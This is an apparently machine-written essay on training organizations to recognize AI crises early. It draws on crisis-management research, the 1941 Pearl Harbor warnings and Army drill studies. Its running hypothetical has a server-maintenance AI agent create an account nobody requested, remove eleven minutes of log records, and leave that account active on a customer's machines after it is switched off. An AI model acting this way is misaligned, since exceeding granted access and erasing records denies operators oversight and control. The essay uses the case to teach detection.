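# Training organizations to recognize AI crises as they happen

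## What recognizing a crisis means, and how exercises train or skip it

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. Officials, managers or soldiers act out or talk through their response to a flood, an epidemic, a hostage taking or an attack, then discuss what went wrong. Between 2024 and 2026, governments also held exercises on AI crises, which are emergencies that an AI system causes or makes worse, such as a cyberattack that AI programs carry out or a model that operates outside its developer's control. In most exercises, the organizers write one scenario, and the players learn at the start that a crisis is under way and practise responding to it.

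An organization preparing for AI crises can copy that structure. It can also train people for an earlier moment, when someone sees a few odd, inconclusive signs and has to decide whether anything is wrong. Should it rehearse particular scenarios, or practise noticing that a crisis has begun?

### Prediction, recognition and adaptation

Researchers disagree about what a crisis is, which matters for training. In an article reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008), Christine Pearson and Judith Clair define an organizational crisis as an improbable, high-impact event that threatens the organization's survival. Its cause, its effects and how to resolve it are unclear, and people believe they must decide quickly. The definition does not require deaths. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) describes one such crisis, the anthrax scare of 2001. The scare killed relatively few people,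 but coming so soon after the September 11 attacks, it caused enough fear to bring parts of the United States almost to a halt for weeks. The harm done so far is therefore a poor guide to whether a crisis has started.

Many researchers count a situation as a crisis only if the people in it see it as one. By that definition, nobody could fail to recognize a crisis. In a 2004 article on simulations in the same collection, Arjen Boin, Celesta Kofman-Bos and Werner Overdijk point out that an organization can slide into crisis while its leaders remain oblivious. If the definition depends on the leaders' perception, analysts have no crisis to study and no basis for designing an exercise about it. Training people to recognize crises therefore requires a definition that allows a crisis to be under way before anyone has noticed it.

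Prediction, recognition and adaptation are different abilities. Prediction is stating before the event which crisis will come, or how likely it is. Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to maintain its servers. In January the company's risk team predicts that the agent will probably misuse its access within two years. Recognition is judging from incomplete signs that a crisis is already under way, and telling someone who can act. In June a night-shift technician sees that the agent has created an account nobody asked for, and that eleven minutes are missing from a log. Either could be a bug, but she judges that something serious is already happening and wakes the head of security, who has the authority to shut the agent off. Adaptation is changing what one does when events depart from the plan or the practised scenario. The company's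 plan is to switch the agent off, but the new account stays active on a customer's machines, so the team drops the plan, phones the customer and cuts the network link between the two companies.

A company can have any one of these abilities without the others. The risk team may be right while the technician, who has never read its paper, mistakes the account for a bug. The technician may also be right but find nobody to tell. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, an analysis of the small events that precede accidents, Paté-Cornell argues that the value of a warning signal depends on the organization around it, which needs channels for accurate communication and a way to filter information and react to true alerts. A course that teaches the technician to spot a crisis but leaves the phone list out of date trains only part of recognition.

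### What each exercise format can train

The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (2017) defines an exercise as a form of practice, training, monitoring or evaluation that involves "the description or simulation of an emergency" and a response to it. This definition assumes there is an emergency, so recognizing one has no obvious place in it.

In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and talk through their roles in an invented crisis. A facilitator presents the scenario and a list of problems, and nobody deploys anything. The tabletop is the only format in the WHO manual that needs no existing response plan. According to the US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), it usually produces recommended changes to plans and procedures. A tabletop exercise can widen people's idea of which crises are possible, which helps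 somewhat with prediction. A facilitator who changes the facts halfway through can also make the players adapt, at least in words. But players get little practice at recognizing a crisis, because the facilitator tells them what has happened before they start to talk.

*PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a WHO tabletop exercise on pandemic vaccines in which teams work through five "missions" in an invented country called Timoa. The first mission opens with a new virus in neighbouring countries, and players must write or revise a vaccination plan. The second opens with WHO declaring a pandemic. No mission has the goal of judging whether the neighbouring outbreak is the start of a pandemic, which is reasonable for an exercise about delivering vaccines. The evaluation covered participants' experience of the day, which they found novel, engaging and relevant to their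 work, so it provides no evidence on whether the exercise helps or harms their ability to recognize a crisis.

A drill is much narrower. People repeat a single operation, such as calling out a response team, until they do it well. The US doctrine lists immediate feedback among the features of a drill, and evaluators measure the results against established standards. Practice in recognition needs the same features. Organizers can create a recognition drill by replacing the call-out with a set of short, ambiguous cases, some of them harmless. The doctrine also requires clear procedures to exist before the drill starts, so the software company would first have to settle which kinds of oddity a technician should pass on, and to whom.

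In a functional exercise, the players staff a command post in real time while the organizers simulate the vehicles, the hospitals and the outside world. A full-scale exercise adds real people and equipment. Both are suited to practicing coordination under pressure, but they limit how much players can adapt, because under US doctrine controllers use a master list of events to keep the players' activity within boundaries set in advance. The controllers introduce new information through injects, which WHO defines as scripted items meant to bring out a specific response, so everything that reaches the players matters. On a real night shift, most messages do not matter, and much of the difficulty is picking out the one that does. Organizers could correct this by starting a functional exercise with hours of routine messages, but few senior staff would agree to spend that much time.

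A war game gives the players more influence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* uses a definition in which the outcome and the sequence of events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". Often some of the players form a red team, which plays the adversary and looks for weaknesses in the other side's plan. Because this opponent thinks and changes course, a war game is the best of the formats for practising adaptation. It is less suited to prediction, and the ministry warns that a war game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Players expect an attack, so they can practise working out where it will come from and what form it will take. They could practise recognizing whether there is an attack at all only if the red team were allowed not to attack.

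### The complaint that exercises start after the alarm

Crisis researchers have complained about this gap for more than twenty years. In *Requirements for emergency management training from a 'passion for failures' perspective*, van Laere, Lindblom and Susi trace the complaint to Boin and Patrick Lagadec in 2000 and to Bertrand Robert and Chris Lajtha in 2002. The complaint is that exercises concentrate on handling information and making decisions once a major crisis is under way. The most difficult and critical moment seems to come earlier, when the first signals arrive and people have to tell a harmless incident from a serious one. Van Laere and colleagues had watched a Swedish town raise the alarm quickly in an exercise but slowly in a real crisis. They add that exercises tend to train central management, while the early signals usually appear lower down. In the software company, that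 would mean inviting the head of security to the tabletop exercise but not the night technician.

In *A New Approach to Crisis Management*, Robert and Lajtha (2002) argued that detailed crisis manuals were unlikely to be used and even less likely to be useful. They wanted continuous, structured learning instead, to give key managers the flexibility and confidence to deal with sudden and unexpected problems. This goal is broader than recognizing a crisis, and much of it is about adapting to one.

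The 2004 article on simulations describes the standard exercise from the perspective of people who ran such exercises. A consultant writes a scenario, often based on a real disaster with some invented surprises. A selected group sits in a room labelled as the crisis center, while staff next door add pressure with phone calls, faxes and news bulletins. If the players depart from the script, the staff may impersonate a higher authority, even the president, to force them back. Players can tell from the start that the situation will escalate whatever they decide, and Boin and his co-authors saw players grow resigned or lethargic as a result. They proposed an open-ended simulation about hostages in a luxury hotel during an athletics event. A local and a national team receive different information and can end the crisis well if they cooperate, and the staff do not interfere. The outcome is no longer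 fixed, but the exercise still begins with the hostages already taken, so players don't have to recognize that a crisis has begun.

These claims rest on the testimony of experienced designers, who do not support them with a count of exercises. There were also exceptions, such as the "start-up exercises" that the Swedish Emergency Management Agency listed as one of its three types, which concentrate on raising the alarm. How far these trained recognition depends on whether players had to notice the crisis themselves, which is not clear from the label. Players who are told that a storm has struck and then call one another are only practising how to use the phone list.

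Building resilience, the usual alternative to scenario training, does not teach people to recognize a crisis either. Boin and Lagadec wanted organizations to shift some effort to resilience from anticipation, which means preparing for specific emergencies. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose definition the 2004 article borrows, described resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers "after they have become manifest", so somebody still has to notice the danger before the organization can respond to it.

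The first core claim of *Sense Making* (2016), a chapter in a textbook by Boin and co-authors, is that many types of impending crisis are very difficult to recognize in advance. Strong indications or outright warnings always seem to turn up afterwards, but the chapter rejects the idea that neglecting them proves officials incompetent. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage about the same problem from the economist's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. Schelling wrote that people are unable "to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. His list of the ingredients of surprise also includes procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of. These are failures to pass on a judgement or act on it,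 and they can occur even when several people in an organization have seen the signs.

Once a crisis has started, there is more to see, and recognizing it sooner can help an organization a good deal even if it predicted nothing. *Sense Making* makes a claim about impending crises, before they escalate. If nobody can see those coming, training people to see them coming is a waste of money, but training people to recognize a crisis that has already started can still be worthwhile.

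### The case for scenarios

People need something concrete to practise on, which an instruction to "stay alert for AI incidents" doesn't give them. Boin and his co-authors observed that most participants in a simulation have never been in a real crisis, and that spending a day making decisions under pressure makes them more willing to look for weaknesses in their own organization and to discuss solutions.

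A detailed scenario also exposes specific faults in a plan. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month war game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Britain reworked its plans for mobilization and transport. In a handbook written to promote war games, the UK Ministry of Defence gives the game part of the credit for the British force being in the right place in 1914. That is a large claim, and it rests on a scenario that happened to come true. The finding about the ships is more reliable. It would have been useful in any war that required sending an army across the Channel, and practice in noticing things would not have produced it.

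Weaker evidence comes from New York, which held a dozen crisis simulations in the months before September 11, 2001. Boin and his co-authors took the praise for Mayor Giuliani's leadership as public confirmation that simulations work, but the praise came from a magazine profile, and there was no comparison with a city that had not practised. The attacks were also easy to recognize as a crisis once the second plane had struck. Some AI crises will be just as easy to recognize, such as the sudden failure of a system that thousands of hospitals use, and for those the response is what needs rehearsing.

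The argument for scenarios that bears most directly on recognition is that people can interpret a sign only if they have an idea of what it might point to. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an intelligence analyst who has seen some signals of an attack and must either alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. The analyst starts with a probability for each possible scenario and revises it as signals come in. An analyst with no scenarios in mind would have nothing to revise. Similarly, a technician who finds eleven minutes missing from a log will treat the gap as a nuisance and file a bug report if it has never occurred to her that an AI agent could delete records.

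Working this way limits the range of scenarios. According to the ministry's handbook, war games during the Cold War became formulaic and settled on a few narrow scenarios. Boin and his co-authors write that widening the range is difficult because players dismiss scenarios they find inconceivable, while the ones they find credible usually concern familiar problems. The handbook recommends using several games, with different scenarios, starting conditions or players, to reach sturdier conclusions, and this is sensible advice for training as well.

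A recognition drill also consists of scenarios, but it uses dozens of short ones that stop before the outcome is known, and many of them would have ended harmlessly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many scenarios to use, where each should begin, and whether they should all end badly. The remaining disagreement, which only evidence can settle, is about whether people who have practised on one set of signs will notice a different set. Trainers call this transfer.

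### Counting hits and false alarms

Paté-Cornell proposes to measure the quality of a warning signal by its rates of false positives and false negatives. A team's performance can be measured the same way. Its hit rate is the share of real crises that it recognizes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it treats as crises. The base rate in the team's environment is how often an ambiguous event turns out to be a real crisis.

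Suppose a team receives 1,000 ambiguous reports in a year and 5 of them are real crises, a base rate of 0.5%. The team catches 4 of the 5, so its hit rate is 80%. It also wrongly escalates 5% of the 995 harmless reports, or about 50 false alarms.

| | Real crises | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4 | about 50 | about 54 |
| Not escalated | 1 | about 945 | about 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

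Only 4 of the 54 alarms, about 7%, are real. This is a good team, and the manager who takes its calls will still find nothing wrong twelve times out of thirteen. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are real is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching more crises barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the team caught all 5, 5 of about 55 alarms would be real, or 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share much more, to 4 of about 14, or 29%. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what the team has to do after each alarm. At the 5% rate, it raises about twelve false alarms for every crisis it catches. That is manageable if each one means an hour of checking logs, but if each one means switching off a service that customers depend on, the team will soon be under pressure to stop raising alarms.

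The share of correct judgements is a useless score here because a team that never escalated anything would judge 995 of the 1,000 reports correctly, while this team judges 949 correctly.

In the same example, an alarm from this team is sixteen times as likely when the report is a real crisis as when it is harmless (80% against 5%). The alarm therefore raises the odds of a crisis from 1:199 to 16:199, which is the same 7% as before. People who judge a warning sign make a rough version of this comparison, weighing how likely the sign would be in a crisis against how likely it would be in an ordinary fault. To do this, they need a picture of the crisis and an equally good picture of the ordinary faults that look like it, but the scenarios in standard exercises provide only the first.

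If an exercise always contains a crisis, its base rate is 100%, the table's column of harmless events is empty, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. A player who raises the alarm at the first message, regardless of its content, scores perfectly. On the 1,000 real reports, the same habit would produce 995 false alarms. A more careful player, who checks whether the odd message has an innocent explanation, looks slow by comparison. Such an exercise can still show whether the phone numbers work and whether the managers cooperate, but a fast alarm in it is not evidence that the player recognized a crisis.

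A drill that measures recognition must include harmless cases, and the players must not know how many. Copying the real base rate is impractical because 200 cases would contain only one crisis on average, and with a single crisis the hit rate can only be zero or 100%. A drill therefore needs a higher share of crises, say 10 in 40 cases. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, the team would then raise 8 correct alarms and one or two false ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be real, compared with 7% at work. People who get used to the drill's rate may escalate too readily at work, or become discouraged when most of their alarms turn out to be false, so trainers would do well to tell them the real base rate. Players in an announced drill also know they are being tested, and probably look harder than they would on an ordinary night shift.

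## Pearl Harbor: an attack rehearsed in 1932 and missed in 1941

On Sunday 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and killed more than 2,400 people. American officers had staged mock raids of this kind for years, and two commanders had described such an attack in writing eight months earlier. Someone should have recognized the attack if knowing a scenario is enough to make people recognize it.

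### The mock raid

In February 1932 the US Army and Navy held Grand Joint Exercise No. 4. In the scenario, an enemy called Black had captured Oahu and a Blue fleet had to retake it. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell took Blue's two aircraft carriers ahead of the fleet with their lights out. Before dawn on Sunday 7 February, about forty miles off the island, he launched some 150 aircraft. His account, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), describes mock attacks on airfields and an army barracks. The pilots met little opposition and all the planes came back. Popular versions exaggerate the attack. American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026), for example, says the planes also bombed ships at anchor, but Yarnell listed no ships among the targets.

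The defenders, called Black, knew they were at war. The Joint Board's *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932* set out rules under which war had already begun, and Black's commander received a message that the Blue fleet had sailed from the West Coast on 1 February. His men had prepared for an air raid. Some of Yarnell's pilots machine-gunned decoys of parked bombers, and others bombed an ammunition depot after Black had moved the ammunition. The rules also reserved the base's naval planes for the attackers, so Black had fewer aircraft to search the sea. The raid still surprised the defenders, but only in its timing and direction.

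According to War Room's *Foreshadow in the Pacific*, the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers and played down the damage ashore. By the evening of 10 February they had cut Blue's air force to 52 planes and put one carrier's flight deck out of action. Yarnell, who led the raid, thought many of these rulings were wrong. But although the exercise had shown that a carrier raid was possible, he still thought an enemy would choose another method. He wrote that no nation was likely to have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences when it could use other means, such as flying from neighbouring islands.

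The idea survived anyway. Samuel Cox, director of the Navy's historical office, writes in *H-001-1/2021* (Cox, 2021) that US carriers "attacked" Pearl Harbor in at least four major exercises in the 1920s and 1930s and surprised the defenders every time. He adds that the admirals in command there in 1940 and 1941 were well aware of the danger.

### The Martin-Bellinger estimate

On 31 March 1941, Major General F. L. Martin and Rear Admiral P. N. L. Bellinger, who would have to direct the air defence of Oahu together, signed the Naval Base Defense Air Force and Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They noted that Japan had never declared war before attacking. They wrote that the most likely and dangerous attack on Oahu would come by air, from carriers within 300 miles, and that at dawn it would probably achieve complete surprise despite any patrols.

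They also warned that any single submarine attack might mean that an undiscovered force of fast ships, with a carrier, was nearby. After such an attack, they wanted fighters held ready for immediate take-off until a search had ruled out an air raid.

Daily patrols in every direction would have given more warning, but the two commanders judged that they could keep these up only for a very short time. The *Report of Navy Court of Inquiry* (U.S. Congress, 1946), from the Navy's own 1944 inquiry, explains why. To spot carriers on the evening before a dawn raid, crews had to search a circle 700 miles from the island and about 4,400 miles around. A crew that could see 25 miles to each side would cover 50 miles of that circle, so the search would take about 90 planes a day. Allowing for rest and repairs, the court put the total needed at 180 to 270. The fleet had 69 patrol planes in Hawaii, and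 the Army had six suitable bombers.

Martin and Bellinger predicted the attack well, but they saw that none of their measures could start until somebody knew that an attack was imminent or had already occurred. Every minute would count after that.

### The morning of 7 December

At 3:50 a.m. the crew of the minesweeper *Condor* saw what looked like a submarine near the harbour entrance. They signalled by lamp to the patrolling destroyer *Ward*, whose crew searched in the wrong direction for about an hour. *Ward*'s captain, William Outerbridge, had been in command for less than two days. He later testified, in the U.S. Congress' *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*, that he told nobody ashore. *Condor*'s crew had not reported the sighting either, and he took this to mean that they doubted what they had seen.

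At 6:37 the officer on the bridge called Outerbridge again. A small submarine was following a supply ship towards the harbour. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had ordered his ships to attack any unescorted submarine in that area, so Outerbridge had, as he put it, no doubt about what to do. *Ward* opened fire at 6:45, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), and sank the submarine. Outerbridge's first radio message mentioned only depth charges. He then worried that people ashore would put the incident down to a whale, so at 6:53 he reported that he had also fired on the submarine, expecting them to realize that nobody fires a gun at something underwater.

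The message reached the watch officer ashore at 7:12, according to the first official inquiry, excerpted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* (2016) portrays the watch officer favorably, and a second destroyer soon had orders to help. But officers relayed the news up the chain of command one telephone call at a time. Lines were busy, and officers repeatedly asked *Ward* to confirm the report before they passed it on. Kimmel heard at 7:35 and was on his way to headquarters when the main attack began at 7:55, seventy minutes after *Ward* had opened fire.

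The Army had its own warning, from radar. After Washington warned in late November of a possible Japanese attack, the Army changed the hours of its new radar stations to 4 to 7 a.m., according to Vintage Aviation News' *The Officer Who Could Have Thwarted the Attack on Pearl Harbor…But Didn't*. On 7 December the other stations shut down at seven, but Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were still operating the set at Opana, on the north shore. At 7:02 they picked up a large formation 137 miles to the north. Elliott telephoned the information center in Honolulu at 7:06, according to the timeline in the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, though the officer who dealt with the report remembered it as about 7:15. The soldiers who plotted radar reports there had just left.

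That officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot working his second shift at the center. His job was to help direct fighters towards enemy planes. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, he had received a brief orientation in mid-November and no training after it. A friend had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop whenever bombers flew in from the mainland, to guide them, and he had heard nonstop music on his drive to work. The blip was on roughly the right course, so he decided it was the bombers and told the privates not to worry about it. They tracked it until about 7:40, when the mountains blocked the signal, and then went to breakfast.

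Tyler's inference was understandable, and the bombers he expected really were on their way. He had a vivid, harmless explanation for the blip and no training in recognizing an attack. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he also told investigators that an alert about a week earlier had been called off, which made him less inclined to expect an enemy.

Out at sea, Outerbridge had just sunk an enemy submarine, but he didn't make the connection either. When he heard explosions from the harbour, he told his second-in-command that somebody must be blasting the new road to Honolulu.

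### Who could have raised the alarm

Lockard and Elliott noticed something odd and passed it to the right place within minutes, and Outerbridge tried hard to make his message convincing. Tyler and the naval officers ashore could have set off a wider alarm. Tyler could at least have asked the bomber command when and from which direction its planes were due. He might also have judged the blip differently if he had known about *Ward*'s submarine, but the Navy had that report and the Army had the radar plot. The Army had asked for six naval officers to serve permanently in the information center, but Kimmel had none to spare.

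Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, is a much better test than Tyler of whether foreseeing a scenario helps. Nothing in Tyler's brief preparation suggests that anyone had taken him through the scenario. Earlier in 1941, however, Bloch had received copies of letters between the secretaries of the Navy and of War that ranked air attack first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor. On the morning of the attack, he heard about *Ward*'s submarine before the bombs fell. According to a report that the U.S. Congress later printed, he considered whether it might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because there had been so many submarine contacts before.

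Knowing the scenario helped Bloch think of the right explanation, but it did not help him tell this report from the earlier ones. He had spent months learning that submarine reports came to nothing. He needed to notice that this time a crew had seen the submarine on the surface and shot at it.

### Signals, noise and slow responses

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave analysts their standard vocabulary for this problem. In her usage, a signal is a clue that points to a particular danger or enemy move. Noise is everything else that reaches the same people, including clues that point the wrong way. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but missed the attack because so much noise surrounded the signals.

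Before an attack, analysts can't tell from a clue alone whether it is signal or noise. Cox points out that US naval intelligence had lost track of Japan's carriers several times earlier in 1941, for up to three weeks, and no attack had followed. Losing them again in the weeks before Pearl Harbor was therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it now appears. Exercises can also add noise. According to the Star-Advertiser, Tyler's other guess was that the blip might be US Navy planes, which was reasonable at a base that American carriers had "attacked" so often in exercises.

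The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that victims of sudden attack have usually had some warning, and that the attacks succeed because leaders doubt it, wait for more information or fear that a strong response will provoke the enemy. Much of this fits what happened in Hawaii. Washington sent Kimmel a "war warning" on 27 November, and the next day the War Department told the Army in Hawaii to take no offensive action until Japan had committed an overt act. Kimmel had also planned an exercise for 29 November in which planes from the carrier *Lexington* would test Oahu's air defences with a mock attack, but Washington cut the exercise short before the attack took place, for fear that Japan would see it as a provocation.

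Staying on alert also had drawbacks. Martin and Bellinger warned that crews would soon wear out if commanders kept half their planes ready to fly at short notice, and that higher states of readiness would cut into essential training. A commander who expects war within weeks has good reason to save his crews for it. Betts's argument implies that better-trained radar operators would not be enough, because someone senior must still accept these drawbacks and act on a warning that may be wrong.

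### Objections

Anyone who reads about *Ward* today is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to judge the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard no ending did. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

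The Navy Court of Inquiry found that nothing about a single submarine near Oahu indicated that an air attack was imminent. Martin and Bellinger had written almost the opposite eight months before the attack, without the benefit of hindsight, though they had said only "might". In the ten days after the attack, *Ward*'s crew recorded eighteen underwater contacts and did not see another submarine. A commander who put his fighters on immediate readiness for each contact would have exhausted his pilots, regardless of how many alerts proved correct. The rule was workable only for strong reports, such as the one at 6:53.

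It's also fair to blame the system more than the training. Tyler said afterwards that the center did not yet have staff who could identify aircraft, and the court found that the radar sets were inadequately manned. The Army's permanent radar stations were unfinished. Kimmel did not receive the decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, which according to Cox contained plenty of signs that Pearl Harbor was a target. Drills would not have fixed any of this. A few rehearsals might have shown how slowly a report travelled by telephone, but officers already knew that the information center was not ready and had met on 24 November to discuss how quickly they could get it ready.

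Even a short warning would have helped. Torpedo planes did most of the serious damage in the first minutes, and the ships' five-inch guns, the best weapon against them, came into action too late. With ten minutes' notice, the gunners could have reached their posts, though perhaps not many fighters could have taken off.

It is uncertain whether drills would have produced those ten minutes, because there was no second information center with a trained lieutenant to compare with Tyler's. The closest comparison is the 1932 exercise, in which Yarnell also surprised the defenders. They had no radar, but they knew they were at war and that a fleet was coming.

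## Two military training experiments: spotting what matters and coping with disruption

Researchers can give people a smaller task of the same kind as the one the lieutenant at the information center faced on 7 December 1941, and measure whether practice makes them better at it. In the 2000s, American researchers did this with Army captains and with the crews of a simulated drone. The captains practiced picking out the important features of a confused battlefield, which is part of recognition. The crews practiced working around sudden breakdowns, which is adaptation. Both kinds of practice seem to help, but the evidence is stronger for the crews because the captains' test had no comparison group.

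### A drill in noticing

Think Like a Commander is a set of short exercises that the U.S. Army Research Institute based on deliberate practice, an idea the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues set out in 1993. In deliberate practice, learners repeat the difficult parts of a task instead of the whole task. A coach corrects each attempt, and they try again straight away. A pilot spends only a small part of an ordinary flight taking off and landing, but may do little else when practising deliberately in a simulator.

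The institute's researchers borrowed a training method from Soviet chess schools. According to *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004), chess students elsewhere studied why one move was better than another. Soviet trainers taught this too, but they also wrote exercises to drill thinking skills, such as searching a position and avoiding errors. After enough of these exercises, students used the skills without effort and could focus on whatever was new in the game.

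The researchers thought that Army officers needed something similar. Lussier and Shadrick explain in *Adaptive Thinking Training For Tactical Leaders* that officers who are told what an enemy has done can usually work out why. But when they have to command in a demanding exercise, with many events competing for their attention, they often fail to ask why the enemy is doing what it does. They already know that the enemy has intentions, so another lecture on the subject would do little good.

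Each exercise, or vignette, begins with a two- to four-minute film that presents a tactical problem. Each officer then types a list, within a time limit, of the things a commander should consider before making a decision. Next, an instructor leads a discussion in which the officers defend their points and think through the consequences of their suggestions. Finally, the officers see about 16 "indicators", the features that a panel of experienced commanders thought important in that situation, and mark the ones they had listed.

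The software sorts the results under eight habits of expert commanders, such as treating the enemy as a thinking opponent and keeping track of what is happening to neighbouring units. An officer who scores 25% on the first of these knows what to look for in the next film. In some versions, the officers also mark which indicators the class as a whole found. Without this step, an officer who had found half of the indicators might leave a good discussion believing he had thought of nearly all of them.

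The drill covers only the minutes before a decision, when someone has to work out which details matter. The officers do not have to choose a course of action, and no vignette has an official solution.

### The captains' scores

Twenty-four captains on a course for tank officers at Fort Knox, Kentucky, worked through seven vignettes in the first half of 2002. Their instructors shortened the time limit as the training went on.

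| Vignette | Minutes allowed | Average indicators found | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6.21 | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 7.75 | 48% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.13 | 51% |
| 4 | 10 | 8.71 | 54% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.50 | 53% |
| 6 | 5 | 9.00 | 56% |
| 7 | 3 | 10.33 | 65% |

Shadrick and Lussier also express the result as a rate, which rose from about 0.4 indicators a minute to 3.4. This exaggerates the improvement. Cutting the time from 15 minutes to 3 would have multiplied the rate by five even if the captains had found no more indicators than before, and some of them may have run out of ideas well before the 15 minutes ended. The number of indicators found is a better measure, and it still rose by two-thirds, from 6.21 to 10.33, despite the shorter time.

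The captains marked their own lists, so they might have become more generous to themselves over time. To check, a tactical expert reviewed everything they had typed and confirmed between 82% and 93% of the indicators they claimed, depending on the vignette. The unconfirmed share grew slightly as the time limits shrank, perhaps because hurried captains typed cryptic notes, but this does not explain the improvement. Even if the expert had confirmed 93% of the claims in the first vignette and only 82% in the last, the average number of confirmed indicators would have risen from about 5.8 to 8.5.

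The cause of the rise is less clear. There was no untrained group, and all the captains saw the films in the same order, so the later ones might have been easier. Experts who rated the vignettes thought they differed little in difficulty. But all seven came from a single scenario, so the captains were also getting to know one campaign. They were also learning what kind of answer the panel of commanders liked.

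A follow-up study, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* (Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz, 2007), tested 143 officers, from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels, on three vignettes without coaching or feedback. The officers found 31% of the indicators in the first vignette and 39% in each of the other two. The captains at Fort Knox had gained about as much between their first two vignettes, so much of their early gain may have come from becoming familiar with what the task required. But the captains went on to reach 65%, while the uncoached officers stopped improving after the second vignette. The two groups saw different films, and the uncoached officers saw only three, but the result is a reason to think the coaching had an effect.

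The follow-up also supports the test's validity, because scores seem to reflect something that officers learn on the job. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan found 40% of the indicators, compared with 33% for those who had not, and lieutenants scored lower than the three higher ranks. However, lieutenants who had deployed did no better than lieutenants who had not.

Shadrick and colleagues then compared the captains at Fort Knox with the lieutenant colonels in the new sample, who had served for about twenty years and averaged about 39%. By the end of their training, the captains scored well above that. The comparison favored the captains, who had a coach, feedback after every film and a list of the eight habits to consult. The researchers warn that captains who score well on vignettes cannot necessarily command like lieutenant colonels.

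Shadrick and Lussier had shown that officers with more field experience scored higher on the vignettes. They had not tested whether officers who practise on vignettes then notice more in the field, or even in a full-scale exercise, which is what an army paying for the training needs to know. They also doubted that seven short vignettes were enough to form a habit. The evidence that the training carried over was anecdotal. Instructors continued to coach by the eight habits in later exercises, and some deployed officers reported that the training had prepared them for events they faced every day.

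The scoring is also a problem for anyone who wants to train people to recognize a crisis. Captains earned credit for each indicator they listed and lost nothing for including irrelevant details, so it made sense to write down as much as the time limit allowed. Every film also contained a serious problem, so the researchers could measure something like a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate.

The institute later applied deliberate practice to emergencies in a training package for National Guard officers. Shadrick, Schaefer and Beaubien (2007), in *Development and Content Validation of Crisis Response Training Package Red Cape*, describe how they built it. Content validation checks that a course covers the right things, but it does not establish that the people who take the course handle crises better.

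### How specific a habit should be

According to Lussier and Shadrick, the Army originally wanted a more ambitious course that would turn officers into "adaptive thinkers" who brought a new quality of thought to whatever they did. The researchers were sceptical because the results of general courses in thinking were far from clear. They assumed that adaptive thinking develops through good experience in one field and does not transfer easily to others.

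Their argument depends on what triggers a habit. "Take a different perspective" applies to almost everything, but nothing in particular reminds a busy officer to do it. "When you see an obstacle that the enemy has built, ask why he put it exactly there" has an obvious trigger, so officers can learn it quickly, but they would need an enormous number of such rules to cover a whole battle. The researchers aimed for something in between: "If the enemy does something unexpected, ask what he hopes to achieve by it."

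The software company from earlier faces the same choice. "Stay alert for AI incidents" is very general, while a specific rule such as "if the agent creates an account, check who asked for it" would catch the new account but not the eleven minutes missing from the log. A rule in between might be to ask, whenever the agent does something nobody requested, what it can now do that it couldn't before. The technician could apply this to both the account and the log, and probably to incidents nobody has thought of.

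This partly supports using scenarios. If people can learn to notice things only within a particular field, their practice has to be full of that field's details, which somebody has to write. But it doesn't support rehearsing one scenario thoroughly. The captains improved even though each film presented a new situation with its own indicators, so they were learning something more general than the answers to a particular problem. It is uncertain how much more general, because they were tested only on the campaign they had been practising on. The researchers also designed the course on the assumption that what people learn to notice in one field doesn't carry over to others, and they did not test that assumption.

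### Practising with things going wrong

Once people have recognized a crisis, they may find that their usual way of working fails. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training Adaptive Teams*, compared three ways of preparing for this. Their crews operated a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground.

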